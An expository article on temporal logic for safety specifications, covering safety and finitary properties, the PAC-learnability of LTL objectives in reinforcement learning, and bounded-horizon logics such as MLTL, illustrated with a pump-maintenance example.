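# Bounded-horizon and finite-trace temporal logic as substitutes for unbounded safety properties

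## Safety properties of runs that never end

A safety property requires that some bad event, such as a pump failing or two trains entering the same stretch of track, never happens. Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for facts that change over time, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, later adopted LTL to specify what the program should achieve. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, but testing and training produce only finite data. As a result, no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour for "never fail" in every unknown environment from a number of samples fixed in advance.

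Bounded-horizon and finite-trace temporal logics are common ways to avoid this difficulty. They keep the operators of LTL but evaluate them over a finite stretch of the run, either because each operator has a time limit or because the run itself ends. Related methods draw the length of the run at random, or repeat a short look-ahead at every step. In each case the designer replaces the original safety property with one that is easier to handle, and a run can satisfy the replacement but violate the original later.

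### Traces and temporal operators

An atomic proposition is a basic fact that is either true or false at a given moment, such as *safe* or *goal*. A trace lists, for each step of a run, the propositions that are true at that step. Steps count from 0, so a trace *w* begins with the entry *w*[0], and *w*[*j*:] denotes what remains of it from step *j* onwards. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, treat every run as infinite, even that of a program that stops: they repeat the final state forever. (Temporal logic on finite traces drops this convention.)

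LTL joins propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and adds four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next") is true when φ holds one step from now. X *safe*: the system is safe at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually") is true when φ holds now or at some later step. F *goal*: the car reaches the goal sooner or later.
- G φ ("always") is true when φ holds now and at every later step. G *up*: the pole on the cart never falls.
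- φ U ψ ("until") is true when ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. *heating* U *boiling*: the heater stays on until the water boils, and the water does boil.

The examples for F and G are standard control tasks that Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) restate as formulas in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Formally, *w* satisfies φ U ψ when there is a step *j* ≥ 0 such that *w*[*j*:] satisfies ψ and *w*[*k*:] satisfies φ for every *k* < *j*. F φ is then an abbreviation for *true* U φ, and G φ for "not F not φ". Operators can also be nested. F G *up* is true of a pendulum that eventually swings up and stays up forever, while G F *up* is also true of a pendulum that keeps falling, as long as it always gets up again.

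### What a finite beginning can settle

An observer sees only a prefix of an infinite trace, meaning a finite beginning. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix of a property as a finite trace *x* such that, for every infinite continuation *y*, the combined trace *x*·*y* violates the property. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. Once a prefix is bad, every longer prefix of the same run is bad too. The bad prefixes of G *safe* are exactly the finite traces with at least one step at which *safe* is false. A tool that finds a violation of a safety property can give the engineer a finite error trace, which makes these properties convenient to check by machine.

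Safety properties include more than the slogan "nothing bad happens" may suggest. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of the requirement that a sequence of 0s and 1s be constant. No single entry is bad by itself, but every violating sequence switches between 0 and 1 at some point, and no continuation after the switch can satisfy the requirement.

Conversely, a good prefix is a finite trace whose every infinite continuation satisfies the property. A property is a guarantee property (Kupferman and Vardi prefer "co-safety") if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa. For example, "always safe" fails on exactly the traces where "eventually unsafe" holds.

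A finitary property is one that a single fixed number of steps decides for every run. Yang and colleagues define it through a horizon: there is a length such that any two infinite traces with the same prefix of that length either both satisfy the property or both violate it. They count the entries in the prefix. It is more convenient here to let the horizon *H* be the last step that counts, so that the prefix has *H* + 1 entries. (Manna and Pnueli use "finitary property" for something else, namely any set of finite traces.)

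Three short formulas separate the classes.

The property "*a* holds for 3 steps", written *a* ∧ X *a* ∧ XX *a*, is finitary with *H* = 2 because it depends only on steps 0, 1 and 2. If *a* is false at any of these steps, the prefix up to that step is bad. If *a* is true at all three, the prefix up to step 2 is good.

"Always *a*" is a safety property because every trace that violates it has a first step where *a* is false, and the prefix ending there is bad. It is not a guarantee property. The trace on which *a* holds forever satisfies it, but every prefix of that trace can also be continued with a step where *a* is false, so none of its prefixes is good, however long.

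"Eventually *a*" is a guarantee property, because the first occurrence of *a* completes a good prefix. It is not a safety property, because a trace on which *a* never holds violates it but has no bad prefix. After any finite prefix of that trace, *a* could still hold at the next step.

The three-step example falls into both classes because the finitary properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. If the entries up to step *H* decide every trace, then each prefix of that length is either good or bad, so the property belongs to both classes. Conversely, take a property in both classes and collect all finite traces that are undecided, meaning neither good nor bad. They form a tree, because shortening an undecided trace leaves it undecided. With finitely many propositions, only finitely many entries are possible at each step, so the tree branches finitely. If it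 had no greatest depth, it would contain an infinite branch by König's lemma. That branch would be an infinite trace with no good or bad prefix, which is impossible because every trace either satisfies the property and has a good prefix, or violates it and has a bad one. The tree therefore has a greatest depth, and one horizon works for all runs. *On Bounded Specifications* reaches the same equivalence through topology, where these properties are the sets that are both open and closed.

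This argument depends on the restriction to finitely many propositions. If the entry at step 0 could be any whole number *n*, and *a* then had to hold for *n* steps, each run would be decided in finite time, but no single horizon would be long enough for all runs.

*Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) identifies the finitary properties in LTL with the formulas whose only temporal operator is X. A finitary property is therefore a finite list of conditions on the first few steps. Designers seldom ask for such properties. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the documentation for the temporal logic library Spot, classifies 55 specification patterns from a 1998 paper by Dwyer and colleagues and finds 37 safety properties and no finitary ones. The patterns are templates, not a sample of deployed specifications, but they suggest that a finitary requirement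 usually replaces something the designer wanted to hold for longer.

A liveness property is one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy, so no finite prefix can rule it out. Alpern and Schneider showed in *Defining Liveness* (1985) that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, *heating* U *boiling* splits into "the heater never turns off before the water boils" (safety) and "the water eventually boils" (liveness). *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves the theorem again, starting from the finite prefixes that confirm or refute a property.

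### Decisions, chance and the probability of satisfaction

In a control problem, a trace results partly from choices and partly from chance. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and a finite set of actions. For each state and action, the MDP specifies the probability of each possible next state, regardless of earlier states and actions. A labelling function maps each state to the atomic propositions that are true in it, which turns a sequence of states into a trace.

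A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies use only the current state, but Yang and colleagues allow a policy to use the whole history of states and actions, because the best policy for an LTL formula may need it. For example, a controller that should wait three steps and then act needs a count of the steps that have passed, which the current state may not include.

An MDP and a policy together determine a probability distribution over infinite runs. The satisfaction probability of a formula φ under a policy π is the probability that a run drawn from this distribution has a trace that satisfies φ:

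V(π) = P( *L*(*w*) ⊨ φ ),

where *w* is now the random sequence of states, *L*(*w*) is its trace, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The optimal policy is the one that makes this number as large as possible. An infinite run counts as 1 if it satisfies φ and 0 if not, so a run that stays safe for a thousand years and then fails contributes nothing to the satisfaction probability of G *safe*.

### The pump

Suppose a controller runs a pump that starts in working order, in state *s*. At each step in *s*, the controller can either service the pump or skip the service. Servicing gives a reward of 0 and leaves the pump in *s*. Skipping also gives a reward of 0, but moves the pump into a chain of ten states, *d*1 to *d*10. The pump spends one step in each, with a reward of 1 per step because it is delivering water and nobody is spending time on maintenance. It then enters the failure state *f*, where it stays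 forever with a reward of 0. The controller's actions have no effect in the chain, and all transitions in the model are deterministic.

The only atomic proposition is *safe*. It is true in *s* and in all ten chain states, and false in *f*. The rule is G *safe*, "always safe". If the controller skips the service for the first time at step *t*, the run looks like this:

| Steps | State | *safe* | Reward per step | Can any policy still prevent failure? |
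|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to *t* | *s* | true | 0 | Yes, until the controller skips at step *t* |
| *t* + 1 to *t* + 10 | *d*1 to *d*10 | true | 1 | No |
| *t* + 11 onwards | *f* | false | 0 | Failure has happened |

Skipping at step *t* earns 10 in total and causes failure at step *t* + 11. A controller that services the pump at every step earns nothing and satisfies G *safe* with probability 1.

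The chain states are doomed, meaning that none of them is a failure but no policy can avoid failure from any of them. The labels do not show this, because five steps of servicing are labelled *safe* at every step, and so are two steps of servicing followed by a skip and the first two chain states. An observer who sees only the labels cannot tell the two runs apart until the pump in the chain breaks down.

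A pump in the chain has not produced a bad prefix either, even though it is certain to fail. A prefix is bad only if every infinite continuation of it violates the formula, including continuations the pump could never produce, and a run of *safe* entries can always be followed by more of them. The pump in *d*3 cannot continue this way, but that is a fact about the pump and does not follow from the formula. When the formula alone makes a violation inevitable, the bad prefix does come early. Kupferman and Vardi's example is G(*p* ∨ (X *q* ∧ X ¬*q*)), which requires that whenever *p* is false, *q* be both true and false at the next step. This is impossible, so a single step without *p* is already a bad prefix. For the pump, the outcome is settled when the controller skips at step *t*, but the first bad prefix ends only at step *t* + 11.

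A designer could close this gap by adding a proposition *doomed*, true in the ten chain states, and requiring that it never hold. Violations would then show one step after the skip. But identifying the doomed states requires knowing where the chain leads.

If the designer replaces "always safe" with "safe at every step up to *H*", the new property is finitary, but it doesn't cover failures after step *H*. The pump fails 11 steps after a skip, so a skip at step *t* violates the bounded rule only if *t* + 11 ≤ *H*. With *H* = 20, a skip at step 9 violates the rule because the pump fails at step 20, but a skip at step 10 satisfies it because the pump fails at step 21. With *H* = 10, the controller can skip at the first step without violating the rule.

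The difference is larger when the controller behaves randomly. Suppose it skips the service with probability 1% at each step in *s*. It stays safe up to step 20 if it services the pump at steps 0 to 9, which has probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. For *H* = 100, the probability is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.40. The probability of satisfying "always safe" is 0, because the controller eventually skips with probability 1. The two finite-horizon probabilities depend on the eleven-step delay between a skip and the failure, which a designer who has only the labels doesn't know.

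## What can be learned from finitely many samples

An engineer who knows every transition probability of the pump can compute the best policy for "always safe" without setting a horizon. Bounded surrogates become attractive when the probabilities are unknown and a program has to learn a policy from trial runs. The engineer must then decide when to stop training, and would like to know in advance how many samples are enough.

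### The guarantee and the theorem

The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A learner collects *N* samples, each one observed transition, and outputs a policy. It meets the standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. With ε = δ = 0.1, a training run must have at least a 90% chance of producing a policy whose satisfaction probability is within 0.1 of the optimum.

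The number *N* may depend on the formula and may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, so it couldn't use a bound that contained them to decide when to stop. A formula is PAC-learnable if some algorithm meets this standard in every MDP, under every labeling of the states.

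Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. "Safe up to step 20" is therefore learnable, while "always safe" and "eventually reach the goal" are not. At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications, for which they needed only one unlearnable specification. Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to each formula separately, so it identifies exactly which LTL formulas are learnable.

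### Two environments that look alike

The proof that non-finitary formulas are not learnable uses a pair of MDPs. Both have three states, *g*, *h* and *q*, and two actions. The run starts in *g*, and either action leaves it there with probability 1 − *p*. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to *h* and action 2 leads to *q*, each with probability *p*. In the second MDP, the actions are swapped. A run that reaches *h* or *q* stays there. The rule is "never reach *q*".

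A policy that always takes the right action satisfies the rule with probability 1, but the right action differs between the two MDPs. Every run eventually leaves *g*, and the action it leaves by determines the outcome. A run that leaves by action 1 ends in *h* in the first MDP and in *q* in the second. Both actions leave *g* with the same probability, so the exit time has the same distribution in both MDPs. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two MDPs therefore add up to 1. For ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the optimum in both.

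Now suppose that none of the *N* samples shows an exit from *g*. The data then have the same distribution in both MDPs, and whatever policy the learner outputs is good enough in at most one of them. In at least one of the two MDPs, the learner is therefore wrong with probability 1/2 or more. The chance of seeing no exit is at least (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so in that MDP the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − *p*)ᴺ. The PAC standard requires this to be no more than δ:

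½(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≤ δ, and hence *N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*).

For δ = 0.1, the bound is roughly 1.6/*p* when *p* is small. It is 16 samples at *p* = 0.1, about 1,609 at *p* = 0.001 and about 1.6 million at *p* = 0.000001. Since *p* can be arbitrarily small, no fixed *N* is enough for all of these environments. The argument needs δ below 1/2, because a learner that may fail half the time can toss a coin. Letting the learner sample any state and action directly, without first having to reach that state, doesn't help because the uninformative samples come from *g*.

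To extend the bound to every non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues use traces they call uncommittable. An uncommittable trace ends in a repeating pattern, but after any number of repetitions it can still switch to a different ending that changes whether the formula holds. For "always safe", the trace on which *safe* holds forever is uncommittable, because an unsafe step can follow any finite prefix. To label the look-alike MDPs, one can put the repeating pattern on the states before the exit and on one of the two branches after it, and the different ending on the other branch. A run then satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the correct branch, so the bound applies to that formula too.

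Every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable trace. The proof translates the formula into an automaton that reads the trace and accepts or rejects according to the cycle in which it ends up. If no reachable accepting cycle had a path to a rejecting one, entering an accepting cycle would guarantee acceptance, so every satisfying trace would have a good prefix and the formula would be a guarantee property. A formula that is not a guarantee property therefore has a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting one, which supplies the pattern and the switch. The same argument with accepting and rejecting exchanged covers formulas that are not safety properties. These two cases are enough because every non-finitary formula falls outside at least one of the two classes.

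### Measured sample sizes

Yang and colleagues also measured how many samples existing algorithms need, testing 15 methods that combine five published ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning algorithms. The main test was "eventually reach *h*" in the look-alike environment. They used five values of the probability *p*, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and 21 values of *N*, from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 pairs of *p* and *N*, they estimated how often each method found a policy within ε = 0.1 of the optimum, repeating the training until the standard deviation of the estimate was at most 0.01.

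The success rate rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as *N* increased, and reaching 0.9 took more samples when *p* was smaller. A second test gave similar results in a grid world with trap cells and sticky cells (where the agent stays put with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9).

The paper's claim that the required number of samples "grows exponentially" as *p* falls is too strong if it refers to growth in 1/*p*. The lower bound grows about in proportion to 1/*p*, so it rises a hundredfold between *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.001. The experiment reduces *p* by a constant factor at each step, so growth proportional to 1/*p* looks exponential in the number of steps. The experiment shows that the methods slow down as the decisive transition becomes rarer, but it covers only two orders of magnitude in *p*, and the impossibility result rests on the proof.

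### What a horizon changes

The pump can be put in the same position as the look-alike MDPs. Suppose that there are two greases, A and B, and that the controller must choose one at each service. The right grease leaves the pump in *s*. The wrong one moves it into the doomed chain with probability *p*. The controller doesn't know which grease is wrong, or how large *p* is. (It does know that skipping the service leads to failure, so it never skips.)

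An endless run uses at least one grease infinitely often. If that grease is the wrong one, the pump fails with probability 1, however small *p* is. As before, the probabilities of satisfying "always safe" for the two possible pumps add up to at most 1, and no fixed number of trials is enough to choose a grease.

By contrast, "safe up to step 100" can be learned from finitely many samples. The pump fails 11 steps after the damage, so only damage at steps 0 to 89 counts. A controller that always uses the wrong grease violates this property with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁹⁰, which is below 0.01 whenever *p* is below about 0.00011. When *p* is this small, either grease is acceptable at ε = 0.01. When *p* is larger, 20,620 services with the wrong grease reveal the damage with probability at least 90%. A learner can therefore try grease A up to 20,620 times, switch to B if A does damage, and otherwise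 keep A. This rule meets the PAC standard with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 for every value of *p*.

If *p* is one in a million and A is the wrong grease, the same rule has about a 98% chance of missing the damage and continuing to use A. The pump then survives to step 100 with probability 0.99991 but eventually fails with probability 1. The learner has met its guarantee for the bounded property but chosen the worst possible policy for the original one.

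Yang and colleagues prove the general result, that finitary formulas are learnable, by turning the formula into a reward. They compile the formula into a finite automaton that reads the trace step by step and accepts or rejects it within the horizon. They then combine the automaton with the environment to form an MDP whose states pair an environment state with an automaton state, so each state records what the formula still requires. The run earns a reward of 1 when the automaton first accepts and 0 at all other times, so the expected total reward equals the satisfaction probability. No reward can arrive after step *H*, so this is an ordinary finite-horizon reward problem, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

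One of these is an algorithm by Dann and colleagues from 2019. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the other quantities, it needs a number of samples of the order of

( |S||A|*H*³/ε² + |S|²|A|*H*⁴/ε ) · log(1/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the combined MDP. For a fixed number of states, doubling *H* multiplies the two terms by 8 and 16. But an automaton for "safe up to step *H*" has to count steps, and this gives it roughly *H* states. The combined MDP grows by the same factor, which raises the powers of *H* in the two terms to 4 and 6, so doubling *H* multiplies them by 16 and 64. For complicated formulas, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

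These figures are upper bounds for a general-purpose algorithm. The pump's behavior does not depend on the step number, so a learner that knows this can use a transition observed at step 5 to predict one at step 50. In the grease example, the simple rule needs about 227,000 trials for *H* = 1,000, 11 times as many as for *H* = 100. The number of trials grows only about as fast as *H*.

### From yes or no to graded values

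Many objectives in reinforcement learning give each run a score instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, found a condition that covers both kinds of objective. They call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon *H* such that any two runs with the same first *H* steps receive scores that differ by at most ε.

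Discounted reward is the standard example. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts 1% less than the one before, everything after the first 917 steps contributes at most 0.01 to the total. A smaller error tolerance requires a longer horizon, but for any tolerance above zero, some finite horizon is enough.

Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. To prove this, Yang and colleagues cut the run off at *H* and score it as if it continued in some arbitrary fixed way, which changes any score by at most a chosen error. They then treat each history of up to *H* steps as a separate state and give the whole score as a reward at the end, which again produces a finite-horizon reward problem. They allot half of ε to the cut-off and half to learning. Dividing ε into thirds would be safer, because the cut-off can make the learned policy look better than it is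 and the optimal policy look worse, but the theorem holds either way. The number of histories grows exponentially with *H*, which the 2023 definition of learnability allows because it no longer requires *N* to be polynomial.

The result covers discounted objectives that approximate LTL. It also covers reward machines, which are automata that output rewards as they read a run, and geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random time.

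A yes/no objective is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary. A run scores 1 if it satisfies the property and 0 if not. With ε = 1/2, uniform continuity gives a horizon *H* such that any two runs with the same first *H* steps have scores at most 1/2 apart. Since every score is 0 or 1, the two runs have the same score, so the first *H* steps decide the property. Conversely, if the first *H* steps decide the property, runs that agree on them have the same score, so the same *H* works for every ε.

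An LTL formula is learnable in every environment only if its verdict does not depend on anything after some step *H*. A numerical score can give later events less and less weight without the weight ever reaching zero, but a verdict is either true or false, so a late event that changes it at all reverses it.

This conclusion holds for LTL formulas, but not for every set of traces. Yang and colleagues give the example of an objective that every trace satisfies except *abaabaaab*…, in which the blocks of *a* keep getting longer. No finite number of steps decides it, since any beginning of the forbidden trace can still continue differently. But a policy that looks only at the current state of a finite MDP produces this trace with probability 0, so any such policy is optimal and there is nothing to learn. LTL cannot express this objective, and they know of no similar objective in the literature.

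### Premises and ways out

The theorem requires one sample size to work in every MDP and assumes the learner has no information about the transition probabilities, so it does not imply that learning "always safe" goes badly in any particular environment. If all the relevant transitions are common, an ordinary algorithm may find an excellent policy quickly. But it cannot verify that it has done so, because the same data could have come from an environment with a rare transition that it hasn't seen yet.

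Designers often know something about the environment. If they know that the wrong grease does damage at least once in 1,000 services on average, about 2,300 trials of grease A are enough to choose a grease with 90% confidence, without a horizon. Yang and colleagues list such knowledge as one way around their result, and a finitary objective as another. A third is to accept a best-effort guarantee. An algorithm that Ashok and colleagues published in 2019 runs for a given time and returns a policy and the ε it achieved. In a bad case ε is 1, so there is no useful guarantee.

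The remaining option is to give the temporal operators a less demanding meaning. Several methods replace the LTL formula with a discounted objective whose optimal policy also becomes optimal for the formula as a tuning parameter approaches its limit. For some of these methods, a setting short of the limit is enough, but that setting depends on the unknown transition probabilities. At any fixed setting, the discounted objective can be learned from a fixed number of samples, but the designer still doesn't know whether the setting is close enough to the limit.

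Given the theorem, more recent work aims for weaker guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) studies the task of reaching a target state, to which learning general LTL formulas can be reduced. In stage *k*, its algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ and sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. The assumption is wrong at first but eventually becomes true, at stage 20 if the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million. Later, ε becomes smaller than the gap between the optimal policies and the next best ones, after which only an optimal policy can pass. The values of δ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

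After some finite stage, every policy that the algorithm outputs is optimal. But this stage depends on the rarest transition and on the gap between policies, so an engineer watching the algorithm cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached it. The guarantee is still stronger than that of a 2025 algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues, which, as Palasamudram and colleagues point out, may output non-optimal policies infinitely often. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) obtains convergence in the limit with a simpler method that never estimates the transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal consider such a guarantee close to the best possible in this setting.

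The same difficulty arises when checking an existing policy. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies whether samples can confirm that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. The proof is a certificate that assigns each state a non-negative rank, such that outside the target the expected rank falls by at least some fixed positive amount at every step. The paper's example has a start state, a middle state and a target, and a run moves from the middle state to the target with only a tiny probability. The ranks 2, 1 and 0 are a valid certificate if this probability is positive, but not if it is zero. A verifier cannot distinguish the two cases until a sample shows the transition, so no number of samples based only on δ and the size of the MDP is enough.

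Akshay and colleagues also claim that no algorithm can learn a correct certificate from such a number of samples. Their argument is weaker here, because in their example a program that always printed 2, 1 and 0 would be correct for every positive probability without taking any samples, though it could not verify that its answer was correct.

Checking "always safe" for the pump has the same problem. A controller that uses only grease A satisfies the rule with probability 1 if A never does damage, and with probability 0 if A does damage once in a billion services. A million services without damage are almost equally likely in both cases, so observing them barely helps distinguish the two.

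## Putting time limits on "always" and "eventually"

The most direct way to give a property a horizon is to attach a time window to each temporal operator. "The pump never fails" becomes "the pump does not fail in the next 100 steps", and "the request is eventually granted" becomes "the request is granted within five steps". The time limit makes the first requirement easier to satisfy but the second harder.

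### Operators with a window

Let *a* ≤ *b* be whole numbers, counted from the current step.

- G[*a*,*b*] φ is true when φ holds at every step from *a* to *b*.
- F[*a*,*b*] φ is true when φ holds at one or more of the steps from *a* to *b*.
- φ U[*a*,*b*] ψ is true when ψ holds at some step *j* from *a* to *b*, and φ holds at every step before *j*.

The window moves with the step at which the formula is evaluated. At step 40, F[0,5] *grant* concerns steps 40 to 45.

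Metric temporal logic (MTL), which dates from around 1990, attaches such intervals to the operators of LTL and also allows intervals without an upper end. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which replaces the atomic propositions with conditions on measured quantities, such as "the temperature is below 90 degrees". Mission-time LTL (MLTL) allows only finite intervals with whole-number endpoints. Engineers use it for aircraft, spacecraft and robots, and *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic* (Kosaian, Wang and Sloan, January 2025) formalized its syntax and semantics for the proof assistant Isabelle.

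MLTL defines "until" slightly differently from MTL, as Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022) explain in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*. In MLTL, φ U[*a*,*b*] ψ requires φ only from step *a* onwards, whereas MTL requires it from step 0. Suppose someone switches a heater on at step 8 and the water boils at step 15. Then *heating* U[10,20] *boiling* holds in MLTL but not in MTL. The two definitions agree when *a* = 0.

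If an MLTL requirement has no stated duration, it applies for the length of the mission, which the engineer knows in advance. Li and colleagues give the example of a drone with half an hour of battery life. If the drone lands before the battery runs out and somebody inspects it before the next flight, "safe for half an hour" may be all the engineer wanted. The time limit is a substitute for an unbounded property only when the system keeps running past the limit.

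### Computing the horizon

When formulas are nested, their windows add up. The following rules give a horizon *h* for any formula whose intervals all have an upper end:

- *h*(*p*) = 0 for an atomic proposition *p*
- *h*(¬φ) = *h*(φ)
- *h*(φ ∧ ψ) = *h*(φ ∨ ψ) = max(*h*(φ), *h*(ψ))
- *h*(G[*a*,*b*] φ) = *h*(F[*a*,*b*] φ) = *b* + *h*(φ)
- *h*(φ U[*a*,*b*] ψ) = *b* + max(*h*(φ) − 1, *h*(ψ))

The last rule subtracts 1 because φ has to hold only at the steps before ψ holds, so at step *b* − 1 at the latest.

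Take the rule that every request in the first 100 steps receives a grant within five steps:

G[0,100](*request* → F[0,5] *grant*).

The proposition *grant* has horizon 0, so F[0,5] *grant* has horizon 5. The implication's horizon is the larger of 0 and 5, and the outer operator adds 100, for a total of 105. This total is exact, because a request at step 100 may still be waiting at step 104, in which case the entry at step 105 decides the formula. The rules overestimate the horizon of some other formulas, such as G[0,10](*p* ∨ ¬*p*), which they assign horizon 10 even though it is true of every trace.

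The rules follow from a translation that removes the intervals. Li and colleagues replace φ U[0,*b*] ψ with

ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U[0,*b*−1] ψ)),

and repeat this until the window is [0,0], where only ψ remains. Each round shortens the window by one step and adds one X. For example, F[0,2] *grant* becomes *grant* ∨ X(*grant* ∨ X *grant*). The horizon is the greatest number of X operators nested inside each other, and the result is a finitary property in the sense defined earlier.

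The translated formula can be very long. G[0,1000000] *safe* is short, but its translation contains a million nested operators, because the seven-digit bound stands for a million steps. Li and colleagues prove that deciding whether any trace satisfies a given MLTL formula is NEXPTIME-complete, while the same problem for LTL is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be easier. If all intervals start at 0, the MLTL problem is also PSPACE-complete.

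The translation also depends on counting time in steps. In continuous time, a signal can change any number of times within a second, so a five-second window does not correspond to a fixed number of observations.

### Which way the error goes

"Always *p*" implies G[0,*H*] *p*, which means that *p* holds at every step up to *H*. The converse is false, since *p* may fail at step *H* + 1. F[0,*H*] *p*, which means that *p* holds at some step up to *H*, implies "eventually *p*". The converse is again false, since *p* may first hold at step *H* + 1.

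A time limit weakens "always" and strengthens "eventually". The pump that skips its first service satisfies G[0,10] *safe* but violates G *safe*. A pump that fails within 10 steps also fails eventually. A time limit strengthens "until" as well, because φ U ψ requires ψ to happen. Li and colleagues prove for MLTL that φ U[0,*a*] ψ implies φ U[0,*b*] ψ whenever *a* < *b*.

In longer formulas, the effect depends on the negations around the operator. If strengthening part of a formula changes the meaning of the whole, it strengthens the whole when that part lies under an even number of negations and weakens it when the number is odd. The left side of an implication counts as one negation. Consider the rule "if an alarm ever sounds, an inspector eventually comes", or (F *alarm*) → (F *visit*). Changing F *alarm* to F[0,20] *alarm* strengthens the condition and therefore weakens the rule, because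 no one has to come if the first alarm sounds at step 30. Changing F *visit* to F[0,20] *visit* strengthens the rule.

The same inequalities hold for satisfaction probabilities under any policy:

P(G *p*) ≤ P(G[0,*H*] *p*) and P(F[0,*H*] *p*) ≤ P(F *p*).

If a robot reaches its charger within 50 steps with probability 0.95, then it eventually reaches the charger with probability at least 0.95. But if it stays safe for 50 steps with probability 0.95, the probability that it stays safe forever is at most 0.95 and could be zero. The bounded test can still expose a bad controller, because a run that becomes unsafe within 50 steps also violates the original rule that the robot must always stay safe.

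If a formula contains both operators, the two effects can combine so that neither version implies the other. The simplest example is "infinitely often *p*", written G F *p*. Suppose the bounded version is G[0,100] F[0,5] *p*, which requires *p* to hold at least once in any six consecutive steps from step 0 to step 105. A trace on which *p* holds at every step up to 105 and never again satisfies the bounded version but violates the original. A trace on which *p* holds only at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on satisfies the original but violates the bounded version, because *p* is false at steps 0 to 5. The same problem arises for any finite bounds *H* and *k* in place of 100 and 5. If *p* is true up to step *H* + *k* and false afterwards, the trace satisfies only the bounded version, and if *p* first holds at step *k* + 1 and then recurs forever, it satisfies only the original.

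### Bounded response

A response rule requires that every request eventually receive a grant. It contains an "always" for the requests and an "eventually" for the grants. A designer can put a time limit on either, both, or neither, which gives four rules, each in a different class.

| Rule | Class | Finite prefixes that settle it |
|---|---|---|
| G(*request* → F *grant*) | Liveness; neither safety nor guarantee | None |
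| G(*request* → F[0,5] *grant*) | Safety | A request with no grant at that step or the next five refutes it; none confirms it |
| G[0,100](*request* → F *grant*) | Guarantee | A prefix that reaches step 100 and contains a grant for every request up to then confirms it; none refutes it |
| G[0,100](*request* → F[0,5] *grant*) | Finitary | The first 106 entries decide every trace |

The rule with the five-step deadline has no horizon, although people sometimes call it "bounded" and assume that it does. The deadline limits how long each request can wait, but the rule still applies to requests at step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. It is a safety property of the same kind as "always safe", and by the theorem on learning from finitely many samples, it is just as impossible to learn in every environment. Only the rule with both limits is learnable in that sense.

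The five-step deadline is useful for monitoring, however. A monitor can detect each violation as soon as the deadline passes, and it only has to store how long the oldest unanswered request has been waiting. Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell show in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* that inner deadlines can be separated from outer operators in this way for any MTL formula, by rewriting it as an LTL formula whose atoms are MTL formulas with bounded intervals. Their monitor uses this form, and its memory use does not grow with the length of the trace.

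Adding the inner deadline strengthens the rule, and limiting the outer "always" then weakens it. The rule with only the inner deadline therefore implies both the original response rule and the finitary one. A designer who wants the original rule can safely aim for the five-step version if the system can meet it. Once the outer "always" is limited, the rule no longer implies the original, because it doesn't cover requests after step 100.

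Designers often substitute in the opposite direction, writing an unbounded formula when they mean a bounded one. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observe that people who write "eventually" usually mean "within some number of steps". Designers leave the number out because they don't know it yet, or because a large number would make the formula's automaton too big. The substitution is sound only if a system that satisfies the unbounded formula also satisfies some bounded version.

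### When one bound covers every run

For a simple event in a finite system without probabilities, such a bound always exists. If the system has *n* states and every run reaches a state labelled *p*, then every run does so by step *n* − 1. At least one state is labelled *p*, so a run that avoided *p* from step 0 to step *n* − 1 would visit at most *n* − 1 different states and have to repeat one. It would then contain a loop without *p*, and another run could follow that loop forever without reaching *p*, which contradicts the assumption.

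The pump attains this limit exactly, since its model has 12 states and a skip at step 0 leads to failure at step 11.

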